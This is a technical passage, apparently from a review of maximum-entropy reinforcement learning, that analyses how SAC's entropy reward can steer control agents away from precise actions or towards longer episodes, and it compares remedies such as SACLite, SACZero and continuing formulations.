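Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also tested active inference with random policies, which makes the comparison fairer given Kiefer's reply. At the setting where the two agents acted about equally randomly and had comparable lifespans, the MOP agent travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, against 3.8 for the active inference agent. The active inference agent did not cover the grid as widely at any setting. They also tested empowerment, a method that seeks states where the agent's actions most influence what it will observe. That agent stayed near one source too, but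 it planned only five steps ahead and the sources are eight steps apart, so its result is weak evidence about the method in general.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, replying to Kiefer, agree that MOP contains an implicit survival mechanism, which comes from giving terminal states a single action. They don't address his argument that real death would increase entropy. They say MOP has the advantage that it needed no tuning, whereas the active inference agent's balance between exploration and caution depends partly on the value they assign to death. But they also assign death a value in MOP, which is zero. A negative value would make a MOP agent head for food sooner and explore less, so its balance also depends on that choice.

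## Vehicles and quadrotors drawn towards states that need no precision

The agents in the chain, the walker and the grid room collected entropy by prolonging their episodes. An entropy reward can also mislead an agent when every route takes equally long, because the agent receives less of it for acting precisely. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, study this effect in control problems where the agent must act accurately at a few critical moments. For example, a quadrotor that is about to lose its path may need nearly exact thrust from each rotor. Once it has lost the path for good, all its actions are about equally bad, so it loses little more task reward by acting at random.

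### A choice between two branches

In their toy task, the agent takes two actions per episode, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to the good branch, and any other leads to the bad branch. On the good branch, the second action earns +1 if it lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. On the bad branch, every second action earns −1. The temperature is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99.

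An agent that cares only about task reward should take the good branch and aim for zero. For a MaxEnt agent, the formula used to solve the chain gives the best soft values of the two branches:

$$V_{\text{good}} = \log\left(0.2\,e^{1} + 1.8\,e^{-20}\right) \approx -0.609, \qquad V_{\text{bad}} = \log\left(2\,e^{-1}\right) \approx -0.307.$$

Discounted by one step, these values become −0.603 and −0.304 at the first decision. The bad branch has the higher soft value, although its reward is 2 points lower.

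Splitting the entropy bonus into a fixed payment per step and a charge for precision, as in the chain, shows where the difference comes from:

| | Good branch | Bad branch |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | +1 | −1 |
| Fixed payment, log 2 | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| Charge for precision | −2.30 | 0 |
| Soft value | −0.61 | −0.31 |

Both branches last one more step, so both receive the same fixed bonus. Without it, the good branch would be worth −1.30 and the bad branch −1.00, so the agent would still prefer the bad one. In SimpleChain, by contrast, removing the bonus was enough to make the agent leave. Here the error comes entirely from the penalty for keeping the action within a tenth of its range. That penalty is log 10, or 2.30, which is more than the good branch's 2-point advantage in task reward.

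SAC learns the precise action, and on the good branch its policy hits the narrow band almost every time. It fails one step earlier, by avoiding the branch that requires precision.

Zhang and colleagues stress that more training does not correct this error. As long as the temperature stays at 1, the bad branch is better under the objective that SAC optimises, so the error remains at convergence. An adjustable temperature should help in this task. An agent on the bad branch acts far more randomly than SAC's usual target entropy requires, so the temperature would fall. Below about 0.87 (2 divided by log 10), the good branch has the higher soft value.

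### From a slight preference to a fixed choice

The exact MaxEnt policy does not abandon the good branch. It chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q), and the two halves of the range are equally wide, so the probability of the bad branch is

$$\frac{e^{-0.304}}{e^{-0.304}+e^{-0.603}} \approx 0.57.$$

By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the agent would average about −0.15 points per episode. That is well below the +1 it could get, but much better than the result Zhang and colleagues report for SAC. SAC's policy settled with its centre in the middle of the bad half, and almost all its episodes ended with −1. PPO learned to take the good branch.

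Part of the gap comes from the shape of SAC's policy, a Gaussian squashed into the range from −1 to 1. On the good branch, the exact policy spreads evenly over the safe band and stops at its edges. A Gaussian has tails, and a miss scores 21 points less than a hit, so SAC has to make its policy much narrower than the band. Its standard deviation there was 0.027, which gives an entropy of −2.19 instead of the exact policy's −1.61 and lowers the good branch's value further. Under SAC's Gaussian policies, Zhang and colleagues report values of −1.696 for the good branch and −0.485 for the bad one. Recalculating from their reported means and standard deviations gives about −1.19 and −0.31. Either way, the bad branch has the higher value, by a much larger margin than in the exact case.

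The Gaussian also has only one peak, which must lie in one half or the other. An agent that samples its actions from the best Gaussian for the recalculated values still takes the good branch about 36 per cent of the time. But trainers usually test SAC with its average action, as Haarnoja and colleagues did. The average lies in the bad half, so the agent then takes the bad branch every time, even though its preference for that branch is modest.

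### How narrow the safe band has to be

Suppose the good branch pays D more than the bad one, and its safe actions cover a fraction f of the range. If misses are very costly, the bad branch has the higher soft value when the charge for precision exceeds D:

$$\alpha\log\frac{1}{f} > D, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad f < e^{-D/\alpha}.$$

In the toy task, D is 2 and α is 1, so the trap works for any safe band narrower than 13.5 per cent of the range. At a temperature of 0.2, which Zhang and colleagues used in their control experiments, the band would have to be narrower than 1/22,000 of the range.

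They show that the temperature can take any positive value if the task designer adjusts the rewards to match. The designer can scale all the rewards with the temperature, or make the bad branch nearly as good as the good one. At a temperature of 0.2 and with a safe band of one tenth, the bad branch would need a reward of at least 0.54, so an agent that took it would lose at most 0.46 points.

A single precise decision therefore loses a SAC agent little entropy bonus at an ordinary temperature. But a robot makes many decisions, often with several controls at once, and the losses add up. A quadrotor that had to keep four rotor speeds within a tenth of their range would lose 0.2 × 4 × log 10, or 1.84, in bonus at every step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total loss is 184 if the quadrotor has to stay this precise indefinitely.

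### Building a trap into any task

Zhang and colleagues generalise the toy task with a construction they call the entropy bifurcation extension. It takes an existing task and a target state s, and inserts a new state before each state the agent could reach from s. In the new state, actions in one interval lead to the original next state, while actions in another lead to a dead end, where the episode terminates with a reward the designer chooses.

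For an ordinary agent, the widths of the intervals don't matter, because it simply takes the better of the two routes. A small extra reward for going on, equal to 1 − γ times the value of the original next state, makes up for the added delay and leaves the best task policy unchanged. For a MaxEnt agent, the value of the new state is

$$V = \alpha\log\left(|A_1|\,e^{Q_1/\alpha} + |A_2|\,e^{Q_2/\alpha}\right),$$

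where |A₁| and |A₂| are the widths of the intervals, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the values of going on and of the dead end. By changing the widths and the reward at the dead end, the designer can give V any value.

The designer can use this freedom to choose the agent's policy at s. To make the agent follow some distribution π, the designer sets the value of each action to

$$Q(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + v,$$

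where v is the soft value that s had before. A MaxEnt policy is proportional to exp(Q/α), so it reproduces π exactly. The soft value of s also remains v, so the agent has no reason to change its behaviour anywhere else. Doing this at every state gives a task in which the best MaxEnt policy matches the worst policy of the original task, while an ordinary agent can still earn as much as before.

The theorem's proof works only if different actions lead to different next states, because it gives each action its own value. The theorem needs this condition, but its statement omits it. In SimpleChain, all leftward actions from a node lead to the same next state, so the construction could shift probability between left and right but could not rearrange it among the leftward actions.

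The proof shows that such a trap can be added to any task, but not how often traps occur in tasks that weren't designed to contain them. The designer has to know the temperature and choose the widths accordingly. To hide a difference of 10 points in a single decision at a temperature of 0.2, the safe interval on the better route would have to be about 10²² times narrower than the range of actions available on the worse one. The loss is unlimited in this theorem but limited in the guarantee discussed for the chain because that guarantee covers finite sets of actions, whereas an interval of continuous actions can be as narrow as the designer likes.

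### Six control tasks

To see whether anything similar happens in more realistic tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared SAC at a fixed temperature of 0.2 with PPO, using five random seeds. SAC did worse in three tasks:

- In Vehicle, a car has to follow a quarter-circle at constant high speed, using steering and throttle. It can slip, and it starts in a position where it has to steer promptly to get onto the track.
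- In Quadrotor, the agent sets the speeds of four rotors to follow a straight path after a small disturbance.
- In Opencat, the agent walks a simulated version of a commercial four-legged robot by controlling eight joints.

SAC did better in the other three: Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing upright and balance using only a motor at its elbow; Obstacle2D, where an agent has to get around a wall; and Hopper, the standard one-legged robot.

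In a simpler version of the quadrotor task, the program switched off the two rotors that the path did not require, and the agent controlled only total thrust and pitch. SAC learned this version quickly, but it failed every time it had to control all four rotors, while PPO could still succeed. The full task is harder in several ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that entropy caused the failure.

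The comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of entropy either. PPO ran with no entropy bonus, but it also differs from SAC in how it collects data, estimates values and limits its updates. To isolate the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained an extra critic alongside SAC's own, using the same data but leaving entropy out of its targets. Its plain values had no influence on the policy, so differences between the plain and soft values show how entropy changes the ranking of actions.

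### What the value landscapes show

In one state from Vehicle, the car is about to leave the track. The soft values are high over a broad region of actions that includes SAC's average action, which steers the car left and keeps it moving forward, further from the track. The plain values peak in a small region of actions that brake and steer the car back. PPO chose such an action in the same state.

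In a similar Quadrotor state, where the craft is falling below its path, SAC applies almost no upward thrust. PPO learned to push harder with the back rotor, and that action has the higher plain value. Zhang and colleagues attribute both cases to the randomness of SAC's policy in the states that follow a mistake, which raises the mistake's soft value.

These plots are better evidence than the learning curves because the agent and its experience are the same for both sets of values. But they cover only states the researchers picked, so they don't show how often soft and plain values disagree, or how much return the agent loses as a result.

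The reward in Vehicle suggests that the entropy penalty for precise control may not fully explain the failure there. The track has a radius of 10, and at each step the car loses 0.3 times the difference between 100 and its squared distance from the centre. A drift of 0.15 lowers the reward by about 0.9 per step. Keeping both controls within a tenth of their range lowers the entropy bonus by about the same amount, 0.92 per step at a temperature of 0.2. Under the best soft policy, the car might drift this far so that it could control its actions less precisely, but it would have no incentive to leave the track.

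The large deviations may therefore come partly from how SAC learns. Early in training, a car that has begun to drift will probably leave the track whatever it does next. The task values of its actions then differ little, so a small difference in entropy can determine which action the agent prefers. If so, the car is more like the agent in the grid room, which got stuck before it had learned a good route, than the agent in the toy task. Entropy matters somewhat more in Quadrotor. The craft loses 5 points per unit of distance from its target, and controlling four rotors precisely lowers its entropy bonus by 1.84, about as much as it would lose by being 0.37 units farther away.

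### Tasks where the same effect helps

In Hopper, SAC's policy at one stage of training leaned the robot further forward than was best under the plain values. This was risky and had a lower expected return at the time, but it later led to faster hopping and higher rewards. Zhang and colleagues argue that entropy misled the agent here too, but that this was useful.

Obstacle2D is a simpler example. The agent starts at (0, 0) and has to reach (3, 0), with a wall at x = 2 that extends two units to either side. It earns points for getting closer and 500 for reaching the goal, and loses 200 for hitting the wall. It can get past the wall in one long diagonal step. PPO moved towards the wall and stayed in front of it, and its policy narrowed until it no longer tried the ends of the wall. SAC's soft values drew it towards the ends, and it got past the wall.

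In Acrobot, both algorithms swung the arm up, but only SAC learned the torque that keeps it there. PPO's policy had narrowed too early in this task as well.

These results show that entropy can help, but they don't show that it has to be part of the reward. PPO had no entropy term in its loss, and adding one might have been enough to keep its policy from narrowing too early. Running PPO with that term would test this.

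### Ignoring entropy in selected states

If soft values mislead SAC at critical moments, using plain values at those moments should improve its performance. Zhang and colleagues tested this with SAC-AdaEnt, which trains both a soft critic and a plain one. In each state, it samples several actions from the current policy and compares their soft values with their plain values. If the two sets are similar enough, the actor update uses the soft values as usual; otherwise it uses the plain ones. The update keeps its entropy term in both cases.

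They also tried SAC with an automatically adjusted temperature, and applied the same change to soft Q-learning, an older MaxEnt method. The table gives average returns (higher is better), with standard deviations in brackets.

| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, temperature 0.2 | −2,004 (868) | −475 (245) | 3,484 (324) |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 (637) | −667 (233) | 2,572 (901) |
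| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 (725) | −248 (45) | 3,285 (958) |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 (453) | −6,083 (1,632) | 2,998 (158) |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 (267) | −4,499 (864) | 3,116 (25) |

Automatic temperature adjustment improved the average in Vehicle and worsened it in Quadrotor. It helped in some of the difficult tasks, but never enough for SAC to overtake PPO, possibly because the target entropy also limits how precise the policy can become. SAC's usual target allows each control an average band of about 18 per cent of its range. If a quadrotor needs more precision than that for most of its flight, SAC will raise the temperature in response.

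SAC-AdaEnt had the best average in both difficult tasks. Its Quadrotor result is more convincing, because it halved the losses and results varied much less between seeds. In Vehicle, runs varied so much that a difference this large could easily arise by chance with five seeds. Soft Q-learning also improved, but in Quadrotor the improved version still did far worse than ordinary SAC, so entropy reward can't be the main reason soft Q-learning failed.

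The similarity test can miss differences in how the critics rank actions. It uses the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, which depends on the overall size of the values as well as their order. Suppose two actions have soft values of −100 and −101, and plain values of −101 and −100. The critics rank the actions in opposite orders, yet the cosine is 0.99995. In tasks where all returns are large negative numbers, such as Vehicle, the program can detect these differences only if its threshold is extremely close to 1.

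Zhang and colleagues do not offer SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm. They say that comparing the landscapes requires a global view of the values in each state, which is unrealistic when there are many controls. They also warn that reducing entropy's influence may reduce its benefits. In Hopper, the average fell slightly and the standard deviation tripled. In Acrobot, the average improved from −45 to −36, but the standard deviation doubled. Nothing changed in Obstacle2D. They did not run SACLite, which removes entropy from the critic in every state, so their results don't show whether an agent gains anything from switching between the two kinds of value.

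### Robots that fall and targets that disappear

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) discuss a related problem in *Mind Your Entropy*. They criticise SAC for setting the same entropy target for all states when some need more precision than others. Their algorithm, DSAC-E, learns separate critics for task reward and entropy, and sets a budget for the total entropy of a trajectory. The researchers made this budget 20 times as negative as usual for Humanoid and Walker2d, two simulated robots that fall easily if they act too randomly.

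That is an average entropy of −20 per control, equivalent to a uniform policy about two billionths of a unit wide. No practical policy needs to be so narrow, so the program would in effect keep lowering the temperature towards zero. DSAC-E achieved a return of 7,780 in Walker2d, up from 6,424 for the algorithm it builds on. But it also improved on that algorithm in Ant, where the budget was the usual size, so separate critics may account for much of the gain.

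Flavin and Sen (2026), in *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, found a case with discrete actions. Their agent loses points for each of three targets until it hits that target. At each step it selects a target and a place to shoot, and only a few of the 300 possible combinations score a hit. SAC performed poorly with its target entropy set to half the maximum, a level that works well in many tasks. With 300 actions, that target is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 17 of them. SAC raises the temperature until the policy is that random, and the entropy bonus then outweighs the task reward. Flavin and Sen conclude that this task needs a target of only 10 or 20 per cent of the maximum, equivalent to choosing evenly among about two or three actions.

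Flavin and Sen also hypothesize that the entropy reward discourages progress. Each hit leaves fewer targets and so fewer good actions, so a successful agent moves into states where it has to be less random. Removing entropy from the critic while keeping the same entropy target would test this. If SAC still failed, the cause would be the randomness that the entropy target forces on every shot, not avoidance of the later states.

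### Precise control with entropy

Controlling a quadrotor directly through its rotor speeds doesn't by itself make SAC fail. *Reinforcement Learning Position Control of a Quadrotor Using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC)* (2025) trained one agent to set the rotor speeds and another to set an overall thrust vector. Each had to fly from a random position to a fixed point and stay there, and after 2.75 million steps both had reached about the same maximum reward. Neither agent had to follow a moving point, which is a different task.

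*FlashSAC* (2026) reports that a faster and more stable version of SAC outperformed PPO across more than 60 tasks in ten simulators. The two performed about equally well when robots had few controls, and the largest gains came in tasks with many controls, such as handling objects with a robotic hand. SAC's losses to PPO in Vehicle, Quadrotor and Opencat therefore don't show how the two compare in robotics generally.

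A robot with many joints can sometimes be precise in the joints where precision matters and random in the others. *FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a MaxEnt algorithm for simulated humanoids with 61 controls. The policy learns a weight for each joint that scales the standard deviation of that joint's actions. The weights always average 1, so one joint can become more random only if others become less random.

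In a basketball task, the weight for the left thumb rose to about 8, while the weights for the legs, torso and right arm fell almost to zero as the ball struck the robot. Xue and colleagues call joints like the thumb "entropy sinks". The robot scored about 1,030, against about 500 for a leading deterministic method, whose robot hit the ball and then fell over. Without the weights, performance dropped and varied more between seeds.

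This algorithm's critic still includes the entropy reward, so precision still reduces the robot's reward, but randomness in movements that don't affect the task can offset the loss. Suppose each control ranges from −1 to 1 and 50 of the 61 joints act uniformly at random. Their total entropy is about 35. The other 11 joints could then each stay within about 2 per cent of their range, and the robot would still meet the target entropy of zero that Xue and colleagues set. The car in Vehicle has only two controls and the quadrotor has four, and at a critical moment all of them may need to be precise.

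## Removing, recentring or extending the entropy reward

SAC-AdaEnt ignores the entropy reward only in selected states, and EAPO limits how far ahead an agent counts it. SACLite and SACZero are simpler because they treat every state alike. SACLite removes entropy from the critic, while SACZero subtracts the entropy reward's running average from it. Yu and colleagues compared both with SAC on 26 continuous-control tasks, using nine random seeds per method. They used settings from their everyday work on these tasks, with which SAC already performed reasonably well, so the comparison, if anything, favours SAC.

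### Twenty-six tasks

All three algorithms started at a temperature of 1 and adjusted it automatically, with learning rates and update frequencies that differed between groups of tasks. The table's fourth column gives the share of training that would pass before the temperature could fall to 0.01. These figures are calculated from the published settings and assume, as for the walker, that the policy's entropy stays above its target.

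| Group | Tasks | Can the agent end an episode early? | Share of training before temperature could reach 0.01 | SAC compared with SACLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-arm manipulation | 4 | No | 2% | Much worse on two tasks |
| Box2D | 4 | Yes | 12–46% | Much worse on BipedalWalker |
| MuJoCo locomotion | 4 | In three tasks | 0.5% | Nearly equal |
| DeepMind control | 8 | No | 5% | Much worse on three tasks, almost equal on five |
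| Safety Gym | 6 | No | 49% | Slower on four tasks, much worse on two |

Locomotion is the main exception to the case against the entropy reward. In Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, a fall ends the episode, so reward inflation is possible, yet the three algorithms learned at almost the same rate. This is probably for two reasons. The program updated its networks after every step, so the temperature could fall very early in training. The tasks also reward the robot for staying up, so an entropy bonus for survival encourages behaviour they already reward. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) lists a constant 1 per step among the terms of Hopper's reward.

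A long period of high temperature can't explain every loss, though. In the manipulation tasks, the temperature could fall almost as early as in locomotion, but SAC still did much worse than SACLite at pushing a box and picking up an object.

For some tasks, Yu and colleagues repeated the runs with a starting temperature of 0.1. This helped SAC in BipedalWalker and LunarLander, but SAC still failed in the pushing task. The lower temperature made SACLite worse on the hardcore version of BipedalWalker and SACZero worse in CarRacing, probably because those agents needed the extra exploration that a higher temperature provides. SACLite did consistently well with a starting temperature of 1. Lowering the starting temperature is therefore a poor substitute for changing the critic.

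### Two causes where no episode can end

The agent cannot end an episode in the manipulation, DeepMind and Safety Gym tasks, so a constant bonus per step cannot change which policy is best. Yu and colleagues suggest two other ways the entropy reward could have harmed SAC.

One is drift. As the temperature falls, so does the average entropy reward, and the critic has to keep relearning the overall level of its values. The robot arm in the manipulation tasks has four controls, and the discount factor is 0.98. If the arm acts uniformly at random, entropy contributes 139 to the correct soft value at a temperature of 1 and only 1.4 at 0.01. The task part lies between −50 and 0, because the arm loses one point on every step on which it has not achieved its goal. (The program also normalised these rewards.)

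Entropy also obscures the task reward. Even if average entropy stays constant, an arm that has to strike a puck precisely receives less entropy reward than one that waves about away from it.

SACZero helps to separate the two explanations because it removes the average entropy reward but keeps the differences between states. It should do about as well as SACLite if drift is the problem, but still fall short if entropy obscures the task.

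| Task | Result | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box | SACZero about equal to SACLite, SAC much worse | Drift |
| Picking up an object | SACLite best, SACZero second, SAC worst | Both |
| Sliding a puck | SACZero clearly worse than SACLite | Obscured task reward |
| Three DeepMind tasks | SACZero no better than SAC, SACLite much better | Obscured task reward |
| Two Safety Gym pushing tasks | SACZero about equal to SACLite, SAC much worse | Drift |

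The Safety Gym result makes sense because the critic's target there has a second source of change. The program keeps adjusting the weight on the safety rule to hold the robot to an average of at most one violation per 2,000 steps. SAC still exceeded that limit at the end of training in the two pushing tasks.

The separation is imperfect because SACZero's running average lags behind the true average, so some drift may remain and make the obscuring effect look larger than it is. Indirect evidence also suggests that drift is not a general problem. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) trained a version of SAC whose actor uses only advantages, which are differences between the values of actions in the same state, so a shift in the overall level cancels out. This version did no better than SAC on 14 tasks. But it still needed a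 second network to learn the overall level, and the continuous tasks were mostly locomotion, where SAC had not suffered.

### Does the entropy reward make policies robust?

The main defence of the entropy reward is that it prepares an agent for surprises. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved a version of this claim in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. Their first theorem, which concerns changes to the reward, shows that an agent maximising soft return also maximises the lowest task return that an adversary could impose by choosing the reward function from a certain set.

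They illustrate it with a single choice between two actions worth 2 and 1. Suppose the adversary may replace these rewards by any x and y that satisfy

$$e^{2-x} + e^{1-y} \le 1.$$

If the agent always picks the first action, the adversary can push the agent's reward down to almost 2 by making y very large. At a temperature of 1, the MaxEnt policy picks the first action 73 per cent of the time. The adversary then does best by setting both rewards to 2.31, so the agent is guaranteed at least 2.31. A looser constraint lowers both guarantees by the same amount.

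In a task with only one decision, however, SACLite would learn the same policy as SAC, because there are no later steps to collect entropy from. The theorem is a reason to prefer the entropy reward over the entropy cost only when one decision affects the next.

The second theorem covers changes to the dynamics, such as an obstacle or a heavier load, and has more conditions than the first. To be robust for a reward r, the agent has to train on a more pessimistic reward, which includes the logarithm of r and a bonus for entering states where outcomes are unpredictable. The set of changes the guarantee covers grows with the policy's entropy. Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness therefore requires a fairly high temperature, and the entropy exploit is also most likely at such temperatures.

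Their experiments support the general idea. In one, a simulated arm learned to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers then searched for the most harmful displacement of the hole. When they allowed displacements of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, the MaxEnt policy still succeeded and the standard one failed. In another, they moved a puck partway through an episode, and only the policy trained with the largest entropy weight coped with large movements. But the standard RL methods they compared with MaxEnt training, TD3 (which learns a deterministic policy) and SVG-0, had no entropy term, so they did not test whether an entropy cost alone would have been enough.

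Yu and colleagues tested SAC and SACLite on a task modelled on one of Eysenbach and Levine's. An agent crosses a square area from one corner to the opposite one and loses a point each time it enters one of two red regions. The best possible return is about 10.3. After training, they added an L-shaped obstacle. Over 500 episodes, SAC then averaged a return of 9.46 and SACLite 9.68.

SACLite may do well here because its critic still accounts for the policy's random actions when estimating task return. A noisy agent that passes close to a red region will sometimes stray inside and lose a point, so the critic learns to assign a higher value to a wider route, even without an entropy reward.

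The difference of 0.22 is no evidence that SACLite is more robust. The test used one map and one obstacle, and the two averages do not show how much results vary between training runs. The test does show that a policy trained without an entropy reward can cope with a new obstacle. It did not cover robots with many joints, changes in mass or friction, or obstacles that an adversary puts in the worst possible place. Yu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

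Their second test concerns changes to the reward. They trained SAC and SACLite at a fixed temperature of 0.1 and evaluated both on the worst-case reward from the first theorem, r − α log π(a|s). SACLite's return changed little, although it had trained on the task reward alone. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the average difference between the two rewards is just α times the policy's entropy, so the test measures how far the policy's total entropy is from zero. It confirms that the entropy cost serves its purpose of keeping SACLite's policy from becoming extremely narrow.

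A more decisive experiment would repeat the peg test with SAC and SACLite at several fixed temperatures. If the entropy reward matters for robustness, SAC should outperform SACLite by a wider margin as the temperature rises.

### Paying the agent after it has finished

An agent stalls in SimpleChain because the entropy payments stop when it reaches the exit. A programmer could let them continue instead. When an episode terminates, the critic's target would then be

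$$y = r + \gamma\,\frac{\alpha\log|A|}{1-\gamma}$$

instead of r alone. The added term is the value of receiving the entropy bonus of a uniformly random policy forever. For an episode of T steps, the fixed payments before the end and the credit after it add up to

$$\alpha\log|A|\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^{T}\,\frac{\alpha\log|A|}{1-\gamma} = \frac{\alpha\log|A|}{1-\gamma}.$$

The total does not depend on T, so the agent gains nothing by prolonging the episode. Each step still contributes the task reward minus the penalty for precision.

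In SimpleChain at a temperature of 0.2, this credit is worth 13.3 at the start for an agent that walks straight to the exit. It raises the soft value of leaving from −1.5 to about 11.9, while the value of staying remains 8.9. The credit would not help in the toy task with two branches, where only the penalty for precision misleads the agent.

Giving an agent a constant reward per step after the episode ends has the same effect on its choices as subtracting that reward from every step before the end. SACZero is therefore similar to this remedy, except that it in effect gives the agent the policy's average entropy reward after the end instead of the maximum. The difference matters in tasks where ending the episode is a failure. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.1 for each step it stays upright, which requires keeping its single control within a tenth of the range from −1 to 1. The table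 compares this task with SimpleChain at a fixed temperature of 0.2.

| Method | Entropy reward after the end | SimpleChain: gain from leaving at once instead of staying | Balancing: net reward per step compared with having fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | −10.3 | −0.22 |
| Credit after termination | That of a uniform policy | +3.0 | −0.36 |
| SACZero | The policy's current average | +3.0 | +0.10 |
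| SACLite | None, before or after | +4.8 | +0.10 |

The figures for SACZero apply when the agent in the chain is still acting uniformly at random and the robot has already learned to balance. The credit makes an agent finish the chain, but it also makes falling over more attractive, because a fallen robot receives the largest possible bonus forever while a balancing robot loses reward for acting precisely.

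Imitation learning has a more flexible version of this remedy. Kostrikov and colleagues had traced survival and termination biases to the implicit zero reward after an episode, so they let the program learn a reward for the absorbing state that follows the end. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) gives the return at the final step as that step's reward plus the discounted sum of the learned reward over every later step. At a discount factor of 0.99, this sum is 99 times the learned reward, so a small error in that reward has a large effect. But because the program learns the reward by comparing the agent's episodes with an expert's, the reward can favour endings that experts reach and penalise those they avoid, whereas α log|A| is the same for reaching a goal and for falling over. The method also requires programmers to add the absorbing state to each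 environment.

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) present a framework for safe reinforcement learning in which breaking a safety rule lowers the probability that the agent will keep collecting reward. They consider two forms of stopping. With an absorbing state, the agent makes no more decisions, so its entropy terms stop too. With virtual termination, the agent earns no more task reward, but it keeps acting and its entropy terms continue.

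Milosevic and colleagues' objective penalises divergence from a reference policy. If that policy is uniform, the penalty includes a constant term for every decision, which they call a "living cost" and which exactly cancels the fixed bonus SAC gives for each decision. With absorbing states, the number of decisions depends on the policy, so leaving out this term can change the best policy. Milosevic and colleagues give one example of this, and SimpleChain is another.

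An absorbing state still lets an agent escape the entropy penalty for precise actions by failing, as the balancing robot does. Under virtual termination, the penalty continues after a failure for as long as the agent acts. Both versions gave good trade-offs between reward and safety in experiments, but Milosevic and colleagues built the first on SAC and the second on a different algorithm, MPO, so the results don't show how much the treatment of entropy after a failure contributed.

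### Versions of SAC without episodes

A program can also avoid the problem by never terminating an episode. When a robot falls, the program puts it back on its feet and treats its new position as the ordinary next state. The agent therefore keeps collecting the entropy reward after a fall.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited time, without a discount factor. Their critic's target is

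$$y = r - \theta + \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a') - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(a'\mid s')}{\pi_0(a'\mid s')}\right],$$

where π₀ is a reference policy and θ is the current estimate of the average reward, including the entropy term. If every step brings an extra constant, θ rises by the same amount and the constant cancels. The algorithm thus recentres entropy automatically.

Farrahi and Mahmood's continuing version of SAC keeps the discount factor and subtracts only the average task reward. The full entropy reward stays in the critic's target, so the average entropy reward can still drift as the temperature changes.

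Removing termination can also remove the agent's reason to reach the exit. If SimpleChain sent the agent back to the left end each time it reached the exit, the step penalty of 0.05 would continue forever whether or not the agent got there. The agent would need a reward for each arrival. At a temperature of 0.2, that reward would have to exceed 1.84, the entropy reward lost by taking four precise steps, for walking straight to the exit to earn more per step than moving at random.

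Farrahi and Mahmood found a similar problem in Hopper. Their agent learned to dive forward, fall, and let the program stand it up again, because diving is faster than hopping. Its average reward was higher than ordinary SAC's in most runs, but it scored less than 1,000 between falls, about what a robot gets for standing still. They removed the constant reward for staying up and added a penalty of 500 for each fall. Continuing SAC then did as well as the episodic version. The penalty needed was 100 in Walker2d and 50 in Ant and Humanoid.

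Choosing such penalties by hand is awkward. Adamczyk and colleagues set theirs automatically, using a running average of the rewards on steps that don't end in a fall. They say that even defining the best penalty is an open question. Their algorithm outperformed three other average-reward methods on locomotion tasks, but they didn't compare it with the same algorithm without entropy, so the result doesn't show what the entropy reward contributed.

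### What current programs do

Most SAC implementations still use the original critic. Kleuker and colleagues report that modern implementations, including the libraries Stable-Baselines3 and TorchRL, learn soft values. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* teaches the same target. *SACn* (2025), which computes targets from several steps of experience instead of one, also starts from the soft value.

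A target that spans several steps contains an entropy term for each step. Earlier researchers found that these terms made training unstable, so they kept only the last one. Kleuker and colleagues kept them all and trained stably on stored experience. Their version did better than ordinary SAC on continuous tasks and was less sensitive to its settings. However, every version of SAC in their roughly 27,000 training runs had entropy in the critic, so the study has no comparison with SACLite.

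*A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) trains a simulated underwater vehicle to follow pipelines. It keeps entropy in the critic and stops the temperature from falling below 0.018, so the bonus never disappears. It also lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 to suit the bonus for completing the route. For each control with a range from −1 to 1, acting at random forever then earns a discounted entropy bonus of at most 0.25 at the minimum temperature, compared with 1.25 at a discount factor of 0.99.

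*Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum for the policy's randomness rather than for the temperature. For continuous actions, the standard deviation may not fall below σ₀(1 − g), where g is the share of the achievable goal reward that the agent currently earns and σ₀ is the starting minimum. This keeps a stalled agent exploring without rewarding it for stalling. But the trainer has to know or estimate the best achievable reward, and the same minimum applies in every state, so an agent that needs precision to make any progress could remain stuck.

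Asad and colleagues found that removing the entropy reward greatly improved discrete SAC on Atari games. With a fixed temperature tuned for each game, the algorithm could do well with or without entropy in the critic, but with an automatic temperature it did well only without it. They recommend using the automatic temperature and leaving entropy out of the critic, which avoids having to tune the temperature separately for each game.

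They also proved that such a combination converges, but only to within some distance of the best soft policy, and this distance grows with the temperature. The drawback is smaller than it sounds because the distance is in soft value, which includes the entropy that the critic omits by design. A policy can therefore fall short by that measure and still be very good at the task.

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) treats the entropy reward as a choice to make for each task. Its algorithm, RLPD, adapts SAC to learn from both new experience and existing data, such as human demonstrations. RLPD always keeps the entropy term in the actor's objective, but adding entropy to the critic's target made performance worse on three of the paper's hardest tasks: moving a ball with a robotic hand, steering a four-legged robot through a large maze,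 and making a humanoid walk using only camera images.

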